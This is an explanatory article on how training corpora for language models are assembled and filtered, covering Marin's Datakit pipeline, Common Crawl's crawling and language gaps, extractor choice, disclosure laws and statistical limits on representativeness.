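# Choosing training text for language models: narrow curated corpora and broad biased ones

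## How a language model's training text is assembled

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, called the corpus. After each prediction, they adjust the model's internal numbers to make the text that actually followed a little more probable. Much of what the model can later do with language and facts comes from the corpus, and someone has to choose what goes into it and how often each part is used in training.

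Some developers choose their text source by source or filter it strictly, which produces a curated corpus that is usually small and narrow. Others start from general copies of the web and filter lightly. The resulting web-scale corpus is large and broad but unbalanced, because some groups of people and some subjects take up far more of the web than others. Many corpora combine the two approaches.

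### Basic terms

Developers count text in tokens, the pieces that software splits it into before training. A short, common word is usually one token, and a long or rare word is usually several. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), which describes the public corpus of that name, reports 0.29335 tokens per byte using the token scheme of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. This is about one token for every 3.4 characters of plain English. Other schemes split text differently, so token counts from two projects are only roughly comparable.

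In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from the whole corpus, which for large models now means trillions of tokens. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since a list of questions is also plausible text. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, defines the next stage, post-training, broadly as everything developers do to a model after pretraining, such as training it further on chosen examples or rewarding answers that software can check. Feuer works on Marin, a project that develops language models in public. Marin made more than 100 post-trained versions of a single base model, Snowball, which was pretrained on ten trillion tokens, so all of them share the same pretraining text.

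Most of a language model's training text starts with a web crawl, in which a program opens a page, saves it, follows its links and repeats. Common Crawl, a public collection of crawls, goes back to 2008. A crawler may save the same news-agency story from three hundred newspaper sites, so a deduplication step finds the copies and keeps one.

A quality classifier is a model that scores documents by how closely they resemble examples someone has labelled as good. If the examples are encyclopedia articles, a forum thread on mending a tractor may score low even if its advice is sound. A toxicity classifier scores text for rudeness, hatred or sexual content, and developers flag text that scores above a threshold they choose. Flagged text may not be harmful, since an insult and a court judgment that quotes it can both score above the threshold.

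Suppose such a classifier is run on a corpus of one million documents, of which 10,000 are harmful, a prevalence of 1%. It flags 16,000 documents, of which 8,000 are harmful. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are harmful, is 50%. Its recall, the share of harmful documents that it flags, is 80%. It flags only 0.8% of the harmless documents, but half the documents it flags are harmless because harmless documents outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1 in the corpus. In practice, the number of harmful documents isn't known in advance. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), which describes a measurement system for an online platform, explains that violations are often rare and human labelling is expensive. A random sample of 1,000 documents from the example corpus would contain about ten harmful ones, too few for a firm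 estimate.

The last term is the mixture weight, the share of the training text that comes from one source. English Wikipedia supplied 6.38 of the 825.18 GiB in The Pile, or 0.8%. Gao and colleagues included it three times in each full pass over the corpus, which raised its weight to 1.53%. The weight doubled instead of tripling because they repeated most of the other sources too. One full pass over a set of documents is called an epoch, so Wikipedia went through three epochs while the web-crawl portion went through one.

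### Marin's Datakit, step by step

Marin uses software called Datakit to turn open datasets into a pretraining mixture. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Datakit prepared the data for Marin's latest large run, apparently the model with 535 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) that the project began training in August 2026.

People first decide which datasets to admit. Datakit began with 152 datasets, which held 18.71 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens, or about 1,350 tokens per document. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, credits Held with finding most of this material, though Hall puts the total at 20 trillion tokens. Marin takes a dataset if its creator has released it under a broadly permissive licence or explicitly allows model training. A catalogue records where each dataset came from and, where possible, the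 exact version. Marin does not republish the data but downloads it from the original source each time, so that anything a creator withdraws also drops out of the pipeline. Marin gives up exact reproducibility as a result. For example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, regularly removes code from its Stack v3 collection when programmers opt out, so two downloads some months apart will differ slightly.

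Most of Marin's training tokens come from a few very large datasets made by the research institute AI2, the chip company NVIDIA, Hugging Face and a European Union language-technology project. These organisations drew on Common Crawl, the Internet Archive and an archive of software. Many small collections add books, mathematics problems, research papers and illustrations written as code. The sizes of the datasets span nearly eight orders of magnitude. Marin therefore chooses most of its text from selections that other organisations have already made, and that text lacks whatever their filters removed.

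Software carries out the next two steps under rules that people wrote. Deduplication across all the sources removed 2.33 billion documents, about one in eight, and 2.13 trillion tokens, about one in twelve. The deleted documents were shorter on average than the rest. Datakit then removes benchmark answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models, and a model trained on the answers will score well without being any more capable. Datakit looks for runs of 13 words that match a benchmark exactly and deletes every document that contains one. This removed another 13.66 billion tokens, roughly 0.05% of the starting total. Exact matching misses reworded answers. In a retrospective on an earlier model with 32 billion parameters, Marin reported that it had discovered only in the closing phase of training that a ready-made bundle of its training data contained problems from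 GSM8k, a benchmark of school mathematics.

After cleaning, documents are sorted by topic and quality. One model assigns each document to one of 40 topics by grouping documents with similar content, without using human-labelled examples. A quality scorer, trained on labelled examples, places each document in one of five bands. The thresholds between bands differ for code, prose and mathematics, so that code is not judged by the standards of prose. The 40 topics and five bands make 200 buckets. A document is not removed just for being in a low band. Held thinks relatively poor text is still useful, since much of what a model will encounter in the world is messy.

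The last step is to decide how much text to draw from each bucket. Marin trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures, scored them on benchmarks, and fitted a formula that predicts the score from each bucket's share of the mixture. The formula guides the final shares, but people choose the benchmarks, which determine what counts as a good mixture. These choices can rest with very few people. Hall credits Held with running the mixture experiments, building the evaluations, and finding most of the data, and Mark Muchane, who had joined weeks before the launch, with building and auditing parts of the quality scoring.

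The run uses 18 trillion tokens. Pretraining was due to end on 1 December 2026, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). About 23 trillion tokens remain after cleaning, so the run is too short for one full pass, and each document Marin repeats displaces others. After deduplication removes the repetition found in the web text, Marin uses the weights to repeat the text it chooses. Held's summary of the pipeline lists no separate step for harmful text.

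### Collecting deliberately, or collecting everything

Datakit gathers first and sorts afterwards. Archivists work in the opposite order, and *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) proposes their practice as a model for machine learning. The paper places collecting methods on a scale from "laissez-faire", which takes material in bulk from wherever it is easy to get, to "interventionist", in which trained staff decide what the collection is for and search for material that fits.

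An archive of this second kind begins with a mission statement. The Schlesinger Library at Radcliffe, for example, aims to document women's lives. At the Hoover Archives, whose staff Jo and Gebru interviewed, a committee turns the mission into a policy on what to collect, what to leave out and where to look. Curators then appraise each group of sources for rarity, authenticity, value to later generations and fit with the mission. Finally, staff go through individual folders or documents and may discard some as private or irrelevant. Archives also record these decisions, including what they rejected.

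Jo and Gebru base their argument for all this labour on two distortions that exist before anyone collects data. "Historical bias" is inequality in society that the records reflect accurately, such as the scarcity of women among past presidents. "Representational bias" is the gap between the world and what has reached digital form, which arises because people without internet access write little of the web and regimes burn their files. Representational bias is hard to correct within a pipeline like Datakit, because Marin can raise the weight of any bucket but can't add writing that was never online.

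They acknowledge that interventionist collecting is slow and expensive, that it gives power to the people who select the text, and that commercial developers have little motive to pay for it. They do not claim that either end of the scale is right for every project. Their examples from news outlets with a political or commercial slant illustrate that human editing does not guarantee balance. They trained no models, so their paper gives reasons for deliberate collecting but does not measure its effect on a language model.

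Scale also limits the comparison with archives. A person who spent one second on each of Datakit's 18.71 billion documents, without stopping, would need almost 600 years. But a committee could appraise the 152 datasets, and Marin's catalogue of origins and licences already resembles an archive's records. The larger difference is that an archive's mission statement names the people or subjects the archive is meant to cover, whereas Datakit's mixture is designed for high benchmark scores, which Jo and Gebru had already described as the usual goal of machine-learning datasets.

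Some projects collect as much text as possible. *Building a Web-Scale Dependency-Parsed Corpus from CommonCrawl* (2017) cites the "unreasonable effectiveness of big data" because methods that learn from text without human labels need very large corpora. The project's stated aim was to make web-scale corpora a commodity. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* applies the same approach at today's scale, with 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. Its makers say that a model's performance depends heavily on both the quality and the size of its corpus, and they chose their filters by experiment. Collecting broadly is attractive because nobody has to know in advance which text will prove useful, but the filters can remove text without anyone noticing if no benchmark measures its value.

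### From BookCorpus to The Pile

The best-known early corpora alternated between these ideals, often for convenience. BookCorpus, which researchers in Toronto and at MIT released in 2015, consists of roughly 7,000 self-published books. OpenAI used it to train the first GPT model, and Google used it to train BERT. The first proper documentation, *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021), reported copyright violations, duplicated books and a skew towards certain genres. Even then, it was unclear whether the surviving files were the version BERT was trained on.

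In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a corpus of 8 million documents (about 40 GB) from web pages linked in posts on Reddit, a discussion site. It used only links from posts with at least three more votes for them than against. OpenAI left out Wikipedia to avoid overlap between the training text and its tests, and used a blocklist of forums with sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content. Jo and Gebru class the method as laissez-faire. They cite a 2013 survey in which American Reddit users were more likely than others to be young, male and urban. They also sketch a companion corpus of colloquial American English from people who seldom write online, which staff would gather through interviews and oral histories.

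The developers of the T5 model built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, by extracting 750 GB of English text from Common Crawl (Turski et al., 2023, *CCpdf*). They selected the text with automatic filters instead of people's votes. Filtering on that scale removes a great deal, and *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), which provided some of the first documentation of C4, argues that developers should record what is missing from such a corpus as well as what it contains.

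The Pile was a partial return to deliberate choice. Gao and colleagues combined 22 sources, totalling 825 GiB, and gave a reason for including most of them. For example, they chose chat logs for spontaneous conversation, Enron's emails because hardly any other source contained email, and patents for technical writing aimed at lay readers. One large component, Books3, came from a private file-sharing site. Models trained on The Pile predicted text from each of its components better than models trained on Common Crawl alone. This is partly because the test passages came from the same sources as the training text, but the Pile models also did better on separate tasks. The corpus contains about 260 billion tokens when counted with GPT-2's tokenizer, while Datakit started with nearly a hundred times as many.

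At that size, software makes most decisions about individual documents. Three questions about those decisions remain open: how selecting text benefits a developer and what the model loses by it, how training on text flagged as harmful affects a model, and whether anyone can measure how often the selection is wrong.

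## What web-scale corpora contain and what developers disclose

Developers can filter or weight only the web pages that a crawler has fetched, and most rely on the crawler of Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit that the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. In a submission to a British government consultation on copyright, Common Crawl estimated that its archive supplies 70–90% of the training tokens of nearly all large language models. The organisation has an interest in a high figure, and nobody can check it for models whose makers publish nothing about their data. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) puts the share at more than 80% for GPT-3, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

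Baack, a researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, read Common Crawl's mailing list, blog and slides, and in mid-2023 interviewed its director and its main crawl engineer for about 40 minutes each. Both rejected the common description of their archive as a copy of the internet. The engineer called its share of all existing web addresses "very, very small".

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl keeps a database of known web addresses, which held 25 billion entries in August 2023. A single crawl fetches less than a tenth as many pages. According to Common Crawl, the June 2026 crawl contains 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains, an average of about 60 pages per domain. The crawler takes only a sample of each site, so even Wikipedia is incomplete in the archive.

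Since 2017, a measure called harmonic centrality has largely determined which addresses the crawler visits. It scores a domain by how easily it can be reached from other domains through links. Each other domain adds 1 divided by the number of links on the shortest path, so a domain that links directly adds 1 and a domain two links away adds 1/2. Suppose 40 domains link to a town council's website, and the council's site is the only one that links to a village choir's. The council scores 40 from those domains. The choir scores 1 from the council and 20 from the 40 domains behind it, for a total of 21. More distant domains add smaller fractions to both scores. A domain with no incoming links scores zero, regardless of the quality of its writing.

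The score affects whether the crawler visits a domain and how many of its pages it takes. Common Crawl then ranks new addresses and those it has not visited for a while higher. The cut-off depends on a monthly quota. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in more "junk". Ranking by links is therefore a rough quality filter that runs before developers apply their own, and it favours sites that other site owners already know about.

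Combining many crawls adds less new text than one might expect from the page counts. Of the 2.10 billion pages in the June 2026 crawl, 479 million had addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before. It had visited the other 77% before, although some of those pages will have changed since.

Common Crawl does little to assess the content of the pages it collects. Staff intervene by hand when the crawler gets stuck in networks of linked spam sites, but they do not remove material such as hate speech, because a researcher might want to measure how common it is. The director thinks developers should deal with such text when they use the archive. This leaves all filtering of harmful text to people who often have no connection with the crawl.

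### What the crawl misses

A public crawler cannot read pages behind a login, private messages, or speech that nobody has written down. Common Crawl collects almost exclusively HTML pages and rarely includes PDF files, a common format for reports and scientific papers. Facebook and other large social media platforms block its crawler. It also misses anything that appears and disappears between two crawls.

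Large sites have an advantage in the ranking but do not necessarily dominate the archive. Common Crawl warns that its highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented because the crawler follows site owners' restrictions and limits the load it puts on their servers. The number of pages from a site is therefore a poor guide to its importance, and the archive can have too little text from both the best-known and the most obscure sites.

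Site owners use a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers may fetch their pages, but compliance is voluntary. Between April 2023 and April 2024, these files came to restrict an estimated 5% or more of the tokens in C4 and two similar web corpora, RefinedWeb and Dolma. For the domains most important to those corpora, the estimate was 25% or more. Owners restricted OpenAI's crawlers much more often than those of other AI developers. Their robots.txt files sometimes contradicted their terms of service, which are often stricter and in 2024 restricted about 45% of the text in C4.

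These figures describe the text a developer would lose by applying the new restrictions to an old corpus. Anyone who already holds an earlier crawl still has that text. The restrictions affect future crawls more, and because they are concentrated on important domains, they change the mix of available text as well as the amount. The New York Times, for instance, now blocks Common Crawl from most or all of its pages. By 2025, the 1,000 most popular websites blocked Common Crawl's crawler more widely than any other.

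People also dispute how well Common Crawl has respected publishers' wishes. In November 2025, the journalist Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that it had misled publishers about honouring paywalls and removal requests. According to Reisner, the archive's public search tool showed no entries for some sites whose pages were still in the data. Site owners' declared restrictions are therefore an unreliable measure of what is missing from the archive.

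Recent crawls also contain text written by language models. A crawl does not record whether a person or a program wrote a page, so estimates of the machine-written share depend on the accuracy of detection software.

### Whose languages the crawl contains

English is the main language of about 42% of the pages in a 2025 crawl, and Russian is second with about 6.5%. English's share of pages is about twice the share of the world's people who speak it (roughly a fifth) and eight times the share who speak it as their first language (about a twentieth). W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* counts websites instead of pages and puts English at 49.5% in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%.

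Part of the imbalance comes from the web itself and part from the crawler. Common Crawl's machines are in the United States, and many multilingual sites serve them the English version of a page by default. A site with equally good English and Portuguese versions may then enter the archive only in English.

The shares also depend on software that predicts each page's language. The program Common Crawl uses recognises 160 of the several thousand languages people speak. It can report up to three languages for a page, but the published table counts only the first. The program may label a page in any other language as unknown or as a related language.

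Less common languages can have very little text in the archive. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an unreviewed, automatically generated report, compiles figures from the official table for an August 2026 crawl. It lists Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, at 0.0127% of pages and Amharic, with about 35 million, at 0.0046%. In a crawl of 2.1 billion pages, Gujarati's share is about 270,000 pages, or one for every 240 native speakers.

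Common Crawl is trying to correct this. Vaughan (2025), an engineer there, reports that 67 volunteers had helped add more than 4,700 addresses of non-English pages to the crawler's starting list. Each address can lead to many more pages, but 4,700 is tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of new addresses in a single crawl. Common Crawl has also worked with language communities on a 109-language test set for language-detection software. Better detection makes the shortage easier to measure and helps staff find more pages.

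The organisation's stated aim has become more ambitious. The engineer Baack interviewed thought the crawl "reasonably representative" but could not say in what way, since nobody knows the size of the web. Skrenta (2026) writes in *Q2 2026 Update* that the dataset should represent the open web in "Language, Community, and Culture". Even a crawl that represented the web perfectly would not represent the world, because the web itself differs from the world, a gap that Jo and Gebru call representational bias.

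### How text extraction changes the corpus

After fetching a page, a developer must separate its text from menus, advertisements and formatting code. Most developers run one program, called an extractor, on every page and treat the choice of extractor as a technical detail. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) tested whether this choice also determines which pages end up in the corpus.

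The researchers, from Apple, Stanford and the University of Washington, extracted text from the same raw Common Crawl pages with three widely used programs. jusText splits a page into blocks and keeps those that look like running prose, based on their length, links and share of common words. Trafilatura is designed to keep lists, tables and comments as well. Resiliparse applies simpler rules and is built for speed. The team then filtered and deduplicated all three versions using the same steps, taken from DCLM-Baseline, an existing open corpus.

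Of the pages that survived the quality filter, 61% did so with only one of the three extractors. All three had read every page, but each gave the filter a different text to score, so a page could pass with one extractor and fail with another. Among domains with at least 50 surviving pages, about one in thirteen got 80% or more of them from a single extractor.

The 39% figure somewhat overstates the difference in content. If two pages carry nearly the same article, deduplication may keep one in the first version and the other in the second, and they would count as different pages. Li and colleagues checked for this by deduplicating the combined corpus again. This removed only 7–8% of its tokens, so most of the difference was not due to duplicates.

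Combining the surviving pages from all three versions raised the yield by 71%, from 386 billion to 662 billion tokens. This increase includes the effect of a slightly looser quality threshold for the two extractors that produced less text. After the second deduplication, the gain was up to 58%. On standard language tests, models trained on the combined text did about as well as those trained on resiliparse text alone.

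A developer could also get more text by lowering the quality threshold for one extractor. When the team lowered it for resiliparse to reach 650 billion tokens, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 52.9 to 47.4. With the combined corpus of 662 billion tokens, the model scored 50.8. Running more extractors thus recovered better pages than accepting lower-scoring ones, although the score was still about two points below the original 52.9.

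A developer who chooses an extractor by general test scores could lose most of the tables on the web without noticing. Models trained on the three extractors' output had similar average scores on general language tests, and for smaller models the differences were probably no larger than those between repeated runs. The researchers then selected pages with data tables, made these a fifth of the training text, and tested the models on questions about Wikipedia tables. The model trained on resiliparse's output scored 11.9 points, against 3.7 for trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText, which usually deletes tables.

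### Whether size brings diversity

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues dispute the usual defence of web-scale corpora, that their size ensures they contain every kind of writer. They argue that internet access is uneven, with young people and rich countries overrepresented. Large discussion sites attract some groups and drive others away, partly through harassment. People who leave may set up their own forums, but these have fewer links, so crawlers are less likely to find them. Filters that delete pages containing listed words can also remove the writing of minorities who use those words about themselves.

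Each of these steps favours people who were already well represented, so a larger corpus collected in the same way repeats the imbalance. Bender and colleagues recommended that developers choose their text deliberately and collect no more than they can document. Baack's later account of harmonic centrality has made the step about links easier to assess. It confirms that a poorly linked site is less likely to enter the archive and will have fewer pages there if it does.

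The argument is stronger about the shares of different kinds of text than about whether a kind appears at all. A corpus compiled by hand can include only sources that someone on the project has heard of. Marin's Datakit began with 152 datasets, whereas one crawl covers 33.6 million domains, many of which nobody would think to list. If the Gujarati figure above is roughly right, the crawler found some 270,000 pages in that language without anyone asking for them. These pages are a very small share of the archive but a useful amount of text, and a developer can repeat them in training or give them more weight.

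Breadth only helps if later steps keep the unusual text, and developers also use Common Crawl for reasons other than breadth. BigScience, a research collaboration that built a multilingual corpus in 2021 and 2022, included a filtered version partly because leaving it out might have invalidated comparisons with earlier models, as Baack notes. Once most models train on the same crawl, a project that uses different sources is harder to compare with them, so the crawl's gaps tend to persist across generations of models.

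### What outsiders can learn about closed corpora

Anyone can inspect C4 or The Pile, because their makers published them. Commercial developers have become less open. OpenAI disclosed nothing about GPT-4's pretraining data, and Meta disclosed nothing about Llama 2's. Both gave competition as a reason.

Two laws now require some disclosure. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers who have released a general-purpose model in the EU since August 2025 must publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the European Commission. Developers of older models have until August 2027. In the template, developers list the main public datasets and the most heavily crawled web domains, describe any licensed, user-supplied and machine-generated data, and explain how they respected copyright reservations and removed illegal content. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able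 to fine developers who don't comply. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of their datasets on their websites, including where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer cleaned or modified it.

Publishers can use these summaries to check whether their sites were important sources. The summaries are less useful for judging a corpus, since neither law requires developers to publish the mixture weights or how much text each filter removed. Some developers volunteer such figures in technical reports. A detailed recent example is Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 501-billion-parameter model that the company released for others to download and run.

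Reflection started with 245 billion raw web pages, some from a selected part of Common Crawl and the rest from outside suppliers. Removing exact copies left 97 billion. The company then separated pages on mathematics, code and science from the rest, because filters that other developers commonly use would have deleted 80–88% of the technical web text it eventually kept. The table shows what happened to the pages next, except those in other languages, which Reflection processed separately.

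| Web text, in trillions of tokens | At the start | After removing near-copies | After rule-based filters | After quality classifiers | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 (none used) | 35% |
| Code | 2.42 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 19% |
| Science and engineering | 6.91 | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 33% |
| Other English | 100.82 | 46.96 | 14.87 | 6.69 | 7% |
| Total | 111.01 | 52.67 | 19.50 | 9.74 | 9% |

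Near-copies account for about half of the starting text, and removing them reduces variety only slightly. The filters then discarded about six-sevenths of the remaining general English text. Reflection designed the filter rules with the help of a language model that scored sample pages from 0 to 4 according to written instructions, so those instructions strongly influenced which English web pages Beam learned from. An outsider can use these figures to calculate what share of the text the filters removed, but cannot tell whose writing it was.

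The final mixture also changes the balance between languages. General web text in English supplies 35% of Beam's training tokens, and web text in all other languages supplies 5%. In Common Crawl, more than half of the pages are in languages other than English. The comparison is rough because pages and tokens are different units and Reflection AI also had other suppliers. Still, most of the imbalance between English and other languages in Beam's web text was the developer's choice. Reflection AI had 1.67 trillion tokens of multilingual web text after filtering and used only 1.19 trillion, while it went through its English web text one and a half times on average.

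For safety, the company filtered harmful content and used automated tools to remove or redact some kinds of personal data. It describes this step in more general terms than its quality filters. An outsider would need labelled samples of both the removed and the kept text to estimate how much harmful text such a filter missed or how much harmless text it removed.

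## What makes a sample of text representative

A sample of text is representative if it matches a larger population of texts in specified ways. The word means little until someone names the population, and the makers of a training corpus could reasonably choose any of several.

Whether a sample of text is representative depends on what it is meant to represent. If the target is all the text people have written, every page counts once, including product listings and spam that hardly anyone opens. If the target is all the text people read, an article with a million readers counts a million times as much as an article with one. A corpus that represented the world's speakers would give each language a share proportional to its number of speakers. Developers could also try to match the prompts people will type into the finished model, which don't exist yet.

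These targets lead to very different corpora. Native Gujarati speakers, for instance, are about 0.8% of the world's population. A developer who matched the distribution of speakers instead of crawled pages would have to raise Gujarati's share of the corpus about sixtyfold.

### What people mean by the word

*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) collects the meanings that different fields give the word "representative". It can mean that a sample is typical, that its proportions match the population's, that it includes every group, or that conclusions from it hold more widely. A corpus can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a corpus with equal amounts of text in 100 languages would include all 100 but wouldn't match the proportions of any real population.

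Chasalow and Levy explain that no sample can match its population on every trait at once, because it would also have to match on every combination of traits. Twenty yes-or-no traits already make more than a million combinations. People have long hoped for a sample that is accurate in every respect. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer, who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, later compared a population and its sample to a large barrel and a small one. He argued that if scoops from every part of both barrels look alike, one can study the small barrel and draw conclusions about the large one.

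Whoever judges whether a sample is representative has to choose which traits matter, and that choice can hide an exclusion. Helen and Robert Lynd chose Muncie, Indiana, for their 1929 book *Middletown* partly for being "as representative as possible" of American life. They had also looked for a homogeneous, native-born population, and they left Muncie's Black residents out of their results.

People collecting data don't always want a representative sample. From the 1860s, the US Department of Agriculture relied on volunteers to estimate the crops in their area, and it valued them for having better judgement than other farmers. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, it began asking farmers to report only on their own farms, so it then mattered whether those farms resembled the rest. A developer who selects well-written explanations for a corpus is, like the early Department, choosing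 sources for their quality. The selection may be good, but it's poor evidence of how most people write.

### How linguists designed corpora

Linguists had to settle these questions in practice long before large language models existed. The Brown Corpus, compiled at Brown University in the 1960s, contains 500 extracts of about 2,000 words each from American English prose printed in 1961. Its makers decided how many extracts to take from each of 15 categories, such as press reports, fiction and learned writing. They then chose the texts largely at random, in most categories from the holdings of two libraries in Providence. Those holdings were the sampling frame, the set of texts that could enter the corpus. The frame excluded private letters, conversations and any book that neither library owned.

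A corpus sampled in proportion to all the language people produce would consist mostly of conversation, because people talk far more than they write, and rare forms such as legal judgments would almost vanish. Biber (1993), in *Representativeness in corpus design*, put variation ahead of proportion and treated a corpus as representative to the extent that it covers the full range of variation. He also recommended building a corpus in cycles, in which the designers study a small pilot corpus, use the variation they find to decide what to sample, collect more text, and revise the design.

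Linguists generally choose texts for a corpus by external criteria, such as who wrote them and for what purpose. The textbook chapter *Unit 2 Representativeness, balance and sampling* explains that a corpus can't show how common linguistic features are if its texts were selected for those features. A quality classifier selects texts this way, since it scores documents by their wording. The filtered corpus is therefore a bad guide to what the web contains, though this matters less to a developer who only wants a capable model. In *Corpus and Text*, the linguist Sinclair (2004) considered representativeness an unsteady notion even when the criteria are careful, but an unavoidable one in corpus design.

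In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the method of sampling instead of to the sample. In the theory that grew from his work, some members of the population may have a much higher chance of selection than others, provided the analyst knows every member's chance and corrects for the differences. A corpus sampled this way could therefore contain far too much Gujarati and still support accurate conclusions about the web. Web crawls do not meet this standard, because nobody knows how likely a given page was to enter the archive.

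### How a small preference outweighs a large sample

The cost of not knowing those chances can be calculated. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits the error of a sample average into three factors:

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and the standard deviation σ measures how much the trait varies across the population. The correlation between having the trait and being in the sample is ρ, which is close to zero if the chance of selection doesn't depend on the trait. The equation is exact however the sample was chosen, as long as the recorded values are correct. If software identifies the trait, any mistakes it makes add further error.

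Suppose a crawl collects 100 million pages from a web of 10 billion, so the fraction collected, f, is 0.01. Half of all pages have some trait, such as being written for a commercial purpose, so the trait's standard deviation, σ, is 0.5. Suppose also that the correlation ρ between having the trait and being collected is 0.005, which most researchers would dismiss as negligible. The error is ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ, or 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, which is about 0.025. About 52.5% of the crawled pages therefore have the trait, compared with 50% of all pages.

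A random sample of only 400 pages would typically be off by the same 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 100 million pages would be off by about 0.005 points, so the slight preference makes the error 500 times larger.

The crawler's preference is easy to overlook. In this example, it collects 1.05% of the pages with the trait and 0.95% of those without it. If it collects ten times as many pages at the same ratio, the share with the trait remains 52.5%, but the usual margin of error shrinks because the standard formula accounts only for chance. More data therefore makes people more confident in a wrong answer, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

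Size does help when the sample approaches the whole population, because the middle factor falls to zero as f approaches 1. Meng compares a 1% survey to which 60% of people respond with administrative records covering 80% of the population. The records are far more accurate if selection is about equally biased in both. But if the correlation is 0.05, even a sample of half the population is no more accurate than a random sample of 400 cases.

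For text, these quantities are usually unknown. Nobody knows the size of the web, so f is uncertain, and ρ cannot be estimated from the sample alone because every page in it was selected. Meng could calculate ρ for surveys of Donald Trump's support in 2016 (about −0.005) only because the election later provided the true figure.

### Vaccine surveys as a measured case

In 2021, several surveys asked American adults whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, while health authorities counted those who had. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares three of the surveys with the official count.

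| Survey | Responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook, run by Carnegie Mellon University with Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Household Pulse, run by the US Census Bureau | about 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos, an online panel | about 1,000 a wave | 4 points |

The official count also had errors, but even if it was off by 5%, the two large surveys were still at least 11 points too high. In April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate for this purpose than a random sample of fewer than ten people.

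Much of the difference comes from how the surveys found people. Facebook invited its own active users. The Census Bureau could contact only the households for which it had an email address or mobile number, about 81% of the total. Ipsos recruited by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had neither. Those members made up only about 1% of its final sample, so they can't explain the whole difference, but the other surveys had little chance of including them.

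Weighting the responses only partly corrected the bias. The Facebook survey's weights adjusted for age and gender but not education, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. The Census Bureau did weight by education and race, but its late May estimate was still more than ten points too high. Within each group, the people who answered evidently differed from those who did not.

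The same Facebook survey did worse in India, where only 40% of adults used the site. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) found an average error of 37 points, against 14 for a telephone survey about a tenth of the size. The telephone survey was a proper probability sample, so good design alone didn't make it accurate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* reports that 29 of 34 surveys in Germany differed significantly from the official vaccination rate.

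Two of the Facebook survey's designers objected to the American comparison. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but they built it to detect local rises in illness, and a constant error does little harm to a comparison over time. They also tested how well the survey ranked the states by vaccination rate. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank them equally well on 27 March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

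Their defence depends on the bias staying roughly constant, but the survey's error on vaccination grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May. The survey therefore exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising as well as how many people were vaccinated. Even so, Yang and colleagues found that it was more informative about changes over time and differences between men and women than about overall rates. The quality of a sample depends on what someone wants to learn from it, and what a language model learns from text is quite different from a vaccination rate.

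### What changes for a language model

A language model predicts what follows a given context instead of estimating a population average. Meng limits his equation to averages and describes predicting individual cases as a harder problem. The surveys therefore show how badly a large sample can miss an average, but not how much a skewed corpus harms a model.

A simplified example suggests when the harm is large. Some people write "04/07" to mean April 7, and others write it to mean 4 July. Suppose the target population is split evenly between them, but 90% of the corpus comes from people who put the month first. A model that has learned this corpus perfectly reads that a deadline is on 04/07 and has to name the month. The table shows how the answer changes if the rest of the prompt contains clues about the writer.

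| Clues in the rest of the prompt | Chance the model gives to April | Correct chance for the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% |
| Wording 20 times as common among people who put the day first | 31% | 5% |
| Wording 1,000 times as common among them | 0.9% | 0.1% |

When a prompt gives no clues, the model reproduces the imbalance in its corpus, but strong clues lead it to almost the right answer despite the imbalance. For example, a prompt written in Gujarati settles the language of the reply, however small Gujarati's share of the corpus. Wrong proportions therefore matter most for short or ambiguous prompts, where the model has to rely on what is most common.

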